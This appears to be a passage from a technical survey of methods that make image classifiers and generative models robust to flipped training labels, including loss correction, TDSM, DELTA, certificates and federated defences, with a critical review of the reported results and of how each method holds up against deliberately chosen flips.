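Any audit will miss some flipped labels, and an audit that deletes suspect examples also removes correctly labelled ones. The alternative is to keep every example and change what the model learns from it. Most methods of this kind come from research on accidental labelling errors, so their designers assumed random mistakes rather than an attacker.

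### Correcting the loss

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) and *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2017) use the transition matrix to correct the training penalty. In one version, called forward correction, the network predicts the true class and the matrix converts this into a prediction of the given label. Training then compares the converted prediction with the given label.

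Suppose 20% of dogs carry the label "cat" and every cat is labelled correctly. If the network gives a picture the probability $q$ of being a dog, the converted predictions are

$$P(\text{label "dog"})=0.8\,q,\qquad P(\text{label "cat"})=1-0.8\,q$$

Of the pictures that clearly show dogs, 80% carry the label "dog", so the corrected penalty is lowest at $q=1$, whereas ordinary training would give $q=0.8$. The correction also works for the blurry animal from the earlier section, which is a dog with probability 0.6. Pictures like it carry the label "dog" 48% of the time, so an ordinary classifier labels them as cats. With the correction, the penalty is lowest when $0.8q=0.48$, which gives the true probability of 0.6.

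Training with the matrix can work even for a class in which most labels are wrong. If 60% of dogs are labelled "cat", images that clearly show dogs are labelled "dog" 40% of the time, and $0.4q=0.4$ again gives $q=1$. The 50% threshold for one-way flips applies only to a classifier trained without the matrix.

Backward correction changes the penalties instead of the prediction. Let $\ell(\text{dog})$ and $\ell(\text{cat})$ be the ordinary penalties for the two labels. In the 20% example, a picture labelled "cat" keeps its ordinary penalty, and a picture labelled "dog" gets $1.25\,\ell(\text{dog})-0.25\,\ell(\text{cat})$. The average over many dogs is then

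$$0.8\,\big(1.25\,\ell(\text{dog})-0.25\,\ell(\text{cat})\big)+0.2\,\ell(\text{cat})=\ell(\text{dog})$$

which is what correct labels would have given. The coefficients come from the inverse of the transition matrix, and some matrices have no inverse. If a share $a$ of dogs is labelled "cat" and a share $b$ of cats is labelled "dog", then

$$P(\text{label "dog"})=b+(1-a-b)\,q$$

With 50% flips in both directions, $1-a-b=0$ and the label is "dog" half the time whatever the picture shows. Every $q$ gets the same penalty, so the network can't learn anything from the labels. Symmetric flips of 90% among ten classes have the same effect.

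Close to that point, the correction can still be computed but is unreliable. With 45% flips in both directions, $q$ is multiplied by only 0.1, so any error in the observed share of labels causes an error ten times as large in the estimate of $q$. In a group of 1,000 similar pictures, chance alone moves the observed share by about 1.6 percentage points, which moves the estimate of $q$ by about 16 percentage points.

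The developer also has to estimate the matrix. A small set of pictures with both given and correct labels is enough. Without such a set, Patrini and colleagues look at the pictures that a network places most confidently in a class and assume that any other labels it predicts for them reflect flips.

### Matching the flips in a GAN

An ordinary conditional GAN learns to draw dogs for "cat" when its training data contain dogs labelled "cat", because it is trained to match those data. Thekumparampil and colleagues prevent this by flipping the generator's labels at the same rate as the data's. If 20% of the dogs in the training data are labelled "cat", the training procedure changes the label to "cat" on 20% of the pictures generated for "dog" before they reach the discriminator. A generator that draws only dogs for "dog" and only cats for "cat" then produces the same mix of pictures and labels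 as the training data, so training no longer pushes it to draw dogs for "cat". If the matrix of flip probabilities has an inverse, no other generator matches the data.

*Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* randomly changes the labels of generated images before the discriminator receives them, using a matrix of the probabilities that each class is mislabelled as another. When the matrix is unknown, a second version of the method learns it along with the generator. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* uses the same relabelling for conditional GANs. For the auxiliary-classifier GAN, it applies forward correction, which uses the matrix to adjust the classifier's predicted probabilities before comparing them with the noisy labels.

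### Weighting a diffusion model's outputs

Diffusion training compares the network's output with a training picture at one noise level at a time, so there is no finished picture to relabel. Na and colleagues instead use their result that, for a given label, an untreated model outputs a weighted average of the right outputs for each true class. Each training step of their method, transition-aware weighted denoising score matching (TDSM), works as follows.

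1. Take a picture $x_0$ with its given label and add noise to get $x$.
2. Estimate the weights $\omega_i$, the probability of each true class $i$ given the label and the noisy picture. This takes the transition matrix and a separate classifier, trained beforehand on the flipped labels at all noise levels.
3. Run the denoising network once for each class with a weight above 0.01, and average its outputs $D(x,i,\sigma)$ with those weights.
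4. Adjust the network to reduce the difference between this average and the original picture:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i \omega_i\,D(x,i,\sigma)-x_0\Big\rVert^2$$

To save memory, the adjustment goes only through the output for the given label.

In the earlier example with cats at +1 and dogs at −1, a picture at −1 with noise 1 and the label "cat" has a dog weight of 0.65. An ordinary model learns to output the average, −0.30, for "cat". The weighted objective instead requires $0.35\,D(\text{cat})+0.65\,D(\text{dog})=-0.30$. All pictures labelled "dog" are dogs here, so $D(\text{dog})=-1$, and the equation then gives $D(\text{cat})=+1$, a clean cat. Na and colleagues prove that this works whenever the matrix has an inverse.

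The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. "Fixed weights" is a simpler version that uses the same weights for every picture and noise level.

| Labels and training | FID | Class-wise FID | CAS, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary | 1.92 | 10.23 | 77.74 |
| 40% symmetric, ordinary | 2.07 | 30.45 | 47.21 |
| 40% symmetric, TDSM | 2.43 | 15.92 | 62.28 |
| 40% symmetric, fixed weights | 3.20 | 16.26 | 63.46 |
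| 40% asymmetric, ordinary | 2.23 | 15.18 | 68.98 |
| 40% asymmetric, TDSM | 2.06 | 12.54 | 71.51 |

With symmetric flips, TDSM undoes 72% of the damage to class-wise FID but only 49% of the damage to CAS. With asymmetric flips, it undoes 53% and 29%, respectively.

With symmetric flips, the correction worsens overall FID, so a developer who checked only that score would reject it. FID may worsen because the corrected model generates typical pictures more often. Its density score, which is higher when generated pictures are close to many real ones, is 111.6, compared with 103.1 for the clean model.

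Na and colleagues prove that a model trained with fixed weights can't converge on the right scores. Surprisingly, it still matches the requested class about as well as TDSM and has a slightly better CAS. Most of the gain seems to come from using the matrix, even with fixed weights. Varying the weights improves the overall FID.

The need for a matrix is a minor problem when flips are random. With a matrix estimated from the flipped labels alone, class-wise FID was 15.83 and CAS was 61.4%. The method also does little harm when the labels have not been attacked. Training on the original labels with an assumed 5% symmetric flip rate changed FID from 1.92 to 1.91 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.51 to 2.67 on CIFAR-100.

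This training method has more trouble with CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class. On that dataset, Na and colleagues compared it with relabelling. They used an existing method called DISC to train a classifier to correct the labels, then trained the generator on the corrected labels. All the flip rates in this table are 40%.

| CIFAR-100 training | Symmetric: class-wise FID | Symmetric: CAS, % | Asymmetric: class-wise FID | Asymmetric: CAS, % |
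|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 15.4 | 89.1 | 23.5 |
| TDSM | 93.2 | 21.2 | 73.1 | 34.5 |
| Relabelling, then ordinary | 67.5 | 42.2 | 78.9 | 39.6 |
| Relabelling, then TDSM | 67.3 | 42.4 | 76.6 | 39.7 |

With symmetric flips, relabelling brings the generator to about the level of clean training (67.0 and 39.5%) and TDSM adds almost nothing, so relabelling is the better choice for a developer who can use only one of the two. With asymmetric flips, the better choice depends on which measure is used.

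On Clothing-1M, a dataset with real labelling errors, TDSM improved FID from 6.67 to 4.94 but raised CAS only from 46.5% to 47.8%. Na and colleagues had estimated TDSM's transition matrix from 25,000 pictures with both noisy and correct labels, so a lack of clean data doesn't explain the small gain in CAS. Real errors probably depend on the garment in the picture as well as its class, and a transition matrix can't represent that because it contains only the error rates for each class.

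### Doing without the matrix

Several later methods try to identify wrong labels during training. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* gives every picture a substitute label, called a pseudo-condition, that starts as all zeros. A small extra part of the network predicts the given label from the noisy picture, and the substitute is moved gradually toward that prediction. Networks fit common patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so the substitutes should be better than the given labels for a while. The method then freezes the substitutes and trains only the generator. It also adds noise to the substitutes.

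These are the reported class-wise FIDs on CIFAR-10, where a model trained on clean labels scores 10.23:

| Symmetric flips | Untreated | TDSM | Pseudo-conditions with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.21 | 12.16 | 10.24 |
| 40% | 30.45 | 15.92 | 10.64 |
| 60% | 51.69 | 41.56 | 33.53 |
| 80% | 79.42 | 78.98 | 68.39 |

Despite the title, the method comes closest to clean training at moderate flip rates. It also depends heavily on details such as the noise on the substitute labels and the stopping point. Without the noise, class-wise FID at 40% flips is 37.09, which is worse than with no treatment. A developer without clean labels would find it hard to check the stopping point.

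The best figures are questionable because the method scores 93.8 on class-wise coverage, a measure of variety, with 20% of labels flipped, while the model trained on clean labels scores 81.6. Flipped labels shouldn't make pictures more varied than clean labels do, so the two figures may have been calculated differently.

DELTA, the method of Wu and colleagues, treats the true class as unknown and alternates between estimating it and training on the estimate. It makes the estimates by using a slowly updated copy of the diffusion model as a classifier, as described earlier. It then uses them as the weights in an objective like TDSM's, alongside the extra classification objective. Estimating the class of every picture this way would be very slow, so DELTA uses only a narrow band of noise levels, which makes the estimates 27.5 times faster without reducing accuracy. DELTA needs no transition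 matrix, but its standard form assumes that all classes are equally common.

In *Guiding Noisy Label Conditional Diffusion Models with Score-based Discriminator Correction*, Cong, Bao and Hoang-Thanh (2025) train a discriminator to guide an already trained diffusion model while it generates. Their training method draws on earlier techniques for finding wrong labels. They report that the approach requires no retraining of the diffusion model and slows generation only slightly. This makes it the natural choice for someone who discovers the flipped labels after an expensive training run, or who has only the finished model.

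Wu and colleagues compared all four approaches on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The pseudo-condition method they tested appears to be the one described above.

| Method | What it needs | Class-wise FID, symmetric | Class-wise FID, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | – | 29.84 | 14.70 |
| TDSM | Transition matrix, known or estimated | 16.42 | 14.96 |
| Pseudo-conditions | A good stopping point | 17.92 | 13.92 |
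| Discriminator correction | A trained model and a discriminator | 21.30 | 15.70 |
| DELTA | Class frequencies | 13.85 | 13.24 |

DELTA ranks first in both columns, but its designers ran the comparison. Their TDSM result for symmetric flips is close to the published 15.92, which suggests they tested that method fairly, but their pseudo-condition result is far from the published 10.64. Cong and colleagues also claim to beat earlier methods, but this comparison doesn't support that claim.

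The asymmetric column is more relevant to attacks, which usually relabel images of one class as another. With asymmetric flips, two of the methods do slightly worse than no correction, and DELTA does only a tenth better. On ImageNette, DELTA reduced class-wise FID from 80.3 to 60.1 with symmetric flips, but only from 62.3 to 58.2 with asymmetric ones. Training on clean labels gave a class-wise FID of 40.2.

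*Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour, 2026) studies flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from random noise to a training picture along a straight line. The method compares the network's error under the given label with its error under every other label. If another label gives a lower error, the example gets a lower weight in the rest of training. Because trying every label takes a lot of computation, the method updates these weights only twice, a quarter of the way and halfway through training. On CIFAR-100, training still took about 1.5 times as long.

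A setting controls how sharply the weights fall. These are class-wise FIDs on CIFAR-10, where clean labels give 11.42:

| Flips | Untreated | Sharp weights | Gentle weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 19.23 | 17.07 | 15.26 |
| 40% symmetric | 33.10 | 16.90 | 25.92 |
| 40% asymmetric | 16.29 | 16.46 | 14.21 |

The method needs no noise model, but its best setting depends on the flips, which the developer doesn't know. As with TDSM, overall FID can get worse. With sharp weights and 40% symmetric flips, overall FID rose from 3.19 to 4.79.

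Kurucu and colleagues also report an accuracy score that they call CAS, though it seems close to a direct count of class matches. Untreated models scored 93.8% with clean labels, 74.5% with 20% symmetric flips and 54.7% with 40%. If flips simply made the same share of correct pictures wrong, the last two scores would be 75.0% and 56.3%. Sharp weights raised the score at 40% flips to 89.4%, which on this reading means they cut the share of otherwise correct pictures that flips made wrong from about 42% to about 5%.

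They report a larger gain on real errors than Na and colleagues did. On a 50-class set of web pictures, the score rose from 34.6% to 54.1% and class-wise FID fell from 65.1 to 60.1. Comparing labels picture by picture may work better on real errors than using a single matrix, though the two studies used different datasets and probably different scores.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that the classifier would have given the same answer for a particular picture if an attacker had changed any $k$ training labels. None of the methods above provides this guarantee.

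Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one by adding random flips of their own. Imagine flipping each label in a two-class dataset with probability $q$, training a classifier, and repeating this many times. The final answer is whatever most of the classifiers say. An attacker's few flips are hard to distinguish from the random ones, so they can't change the vote much. If a share $p$ of the classifiers agree, the answer is safe against $k$ flips whenever

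$$k\,(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}\;<\;-\tfrac12\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)$$

The left side is the KL divergence between the random labels with and without the attacker's changes. The right side is the smallest divergence that could bring the majority down to half. With $q=0.1$ and 99.9% agreement, the guarantee covers one label flipped by the attacker. Raising $q$ to 0.4 extends it to 34 flipped labels at the same agreement, but only six if agreement falls to 90%. More random flips therefore give a stronger guarantee, provided the classifiers still agree. Rosenfeld and colleagues use linear classifiers, for which they can calculate a bound on $p$ without training thousands of models.

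*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) splits the training set into many parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a vote. A flipped label affects only one part and so at most one vote. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote "dog" and 200 vote "cat", each flip can narrow the lead of 500 by at most two, so "dog" still wins after any 249 flips. The weakness is that each classifier has few labels, only 50 if CIFAR-10 is split 1,000 ways. In the paper's version for label flipping, every classifier can also learn from all the training images without using their labels, since the attacker changes only the labels.

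Levine and Feizi report how many flips at least half of the test pictures are certain to survive:

| Dataset | Partitioned training | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | over 600 | under 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | over 300 | 175 |

On CIFAR-10, 300 flips are 0.6% of the training set. The guarantee also applies to pictures with a trigger, if the classifier's answer for that exact picture has a certificate. Protection against this many flips is useful because FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels, reached a 55% success rate with 300 flips on an ordinary network. But most FLIP experiments used 1,500 flips, well beyond what these certificates cover for a typical picture.

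A certificate may also underestimate how many flips a classifier can withstand. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the exact answer for very wide networks. Their training follows a formula simple enough to turn the attacker's two-level problem into a mixed-integer linear program. The paper applies this method to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Solving such a program can take exponentially long, so the method is hard to extend to image datasets with tens of thousands of labels.

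All three certificates cover classifiers but not image generators. Voting works for classifiers because they choose from a few labels, but two different pictures of a cat can't be counted as the same vote. One could train 100 generators on separate parts of the data and pick one at random for each request. Ten flips could then affect at most ten generators, so each request would have at least a 90% chance of going to an unaffected one. This guarantee would be valid but not worthwhile, because each generator would train on only 1% of the data. For an ordinary generator trained on 5,000 pictures per class, ten flips should change only about 0.2% of the pictures generated for one class, but this estimate relies on the mixture theory and isn't proven.

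### Defences in federated training

A federated server does not have the clients' labels, so it cannot correct them and must judge clients by what they send. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) has each client test the shared model on its own data and report the accuracy. If honest clients dominate training, the model's predictions will not match flipped labels, so its accuracy on an attacker's data will be low. When a client's accuracy is below average, the server reduces its trust in that client in proportion to the square of the shortfall. It excludes a client after six rounds of very low trust.

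In experiments with AntiFLipper, 40% of the clients swapped the labels of every class with those of another. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over all training rounds was 70.1% with AntiFLipper and 47.2% with plain averaging. AntiFLipper found every malicious client and excluded no honest ones. Three older defences matched its accuracy when the data were evenly divided among clients. However, two of them took at least seven times as long to run on the server, and the third, FoolsGold, fell below 1% accuracy in the same test on MNIST.

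AntiFLipper relies on an accuracy figure calculated on the attacker's own device, so it works only if the attacker can't alter that figure. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that partial flips might avoid detection. A client that relabels only cats as dogs loses accuracy on about a tenth of its data, so its shortfall would be about a tenth of that from flipping every label, and its penalty about a hundredth. Under their settings, I estimate that AntiFLipper would take around 300 rounds to exclude this client, while the CIFAR-10 experiments lasted 100.

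*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence against flips from one class to another. The server compares the changes that clients make to the model's last layer. It learns the normal range of these changes during opening rounds that are assumed to be free of attackers, then rejects any client outside that range. On Fashion-MNIST, with five such rounds and 25% malicious clients, the model correctly classified 92.3% of images from the class whose labels were flipped, compared with 80.5% to 88.8% for four older defences. With 5% malicious clients, the gap was much smaller (95.9%, compared with 93.3% to 95.6%). An attacker who took part from the start could distort the range the server learns.

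Researchers disagree about whether such high shares of malicious clients are realistic. *Back to the Drawing Board* concludes that federated systems in real use are highly robust even with simple defences that add little overhead, because an attacker can compromise so few devices. *Fake or Compromised?* argues that an attacker can register fake clients cheaply. The small gap in *GShield* at 5% fits the more optimistic view. AntiFLipper's test at 40% has little relevance to a service with millions of devices, and more to systems with open registration or a small group of institutions.

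Both defences protect classifiers. A class-conditional GAN has no classification accuracy for clients to report, and nobody seems to have tested either defence on Shah and Ghosh's attack.

### Random errors and chosen flips

Loss correction, the noise-robust GANs and TDSM all assume that every picture in a class is equally likely to have its label flipped. DELTA's theory relies on the same assumption, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation. A simple attack may satisfy this assumption. For example, an attacker who labels randomly chosen dog pictures as cats produces flips that a transition matrix can describe.

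Forward correction can fail when an attacker chooses which pictures to relabel, because the matrix contains only the average flip rate for each class. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 black poodles in a class of 5,000 dogs are labelled "cat", so the true matrix has a flip rate of 1.2% from dog to cat. Forward correction finds the probability $q$ that a black poodle is a dog by solving $0.988\,q=0.4$, which gives 0.405, compared with 0.4 without the correction. The classifier therefore still calls every black poodle a cat, even with a perfectly estimated matrix.

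TDSM fails in the same way. For a clearly visible poodle labelled "cat", the correct dog weight is 1. The method instead calculates

$$\omega_{\text{dog}}=\frac{0.012\times 0.405}{0.6}\approx 0.008$$

and trains the generator to draw that poodle for "cat" almost as if no correction were in use.

Methods that judge each picture separately don't need the matrix, but they may still fail. Suppose there is enough noise to hide a dog's breed but not its species. The only pictures labelled "cat" that look like dogs are poodles, so the network can restore a poodle well when given that label, whereas with "dog" it has to average over many breeds. The method of Kurucu and colleagues would then treat "cat" as the better fit and reduce the weight of the correctly labelled poodles. At higher noise the comparison would favour "dog", so the overall result is hard to predict.

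The experiments don't show whether these methods work against flips chosen to defeat them. Kurucu and colleagues report that their method helps when 40% of labels are flipped in a way that depends on the example, but they tested it on two-dimensional points, and the flips weren't chosen to defeat it. The tests of the diffusion methods use random flips or real errors. Methods that handle these may not handle chosen flips. Among classifiers, a noise-tolerant SVM coped with random flips but did much worse under those chosen in Xiao and colleagues' attack. A similar test for generators would take fairly few resources. It would involve relabelling most of one recognisable group, training with each correction, and counting how often that group appears under the wrong label.
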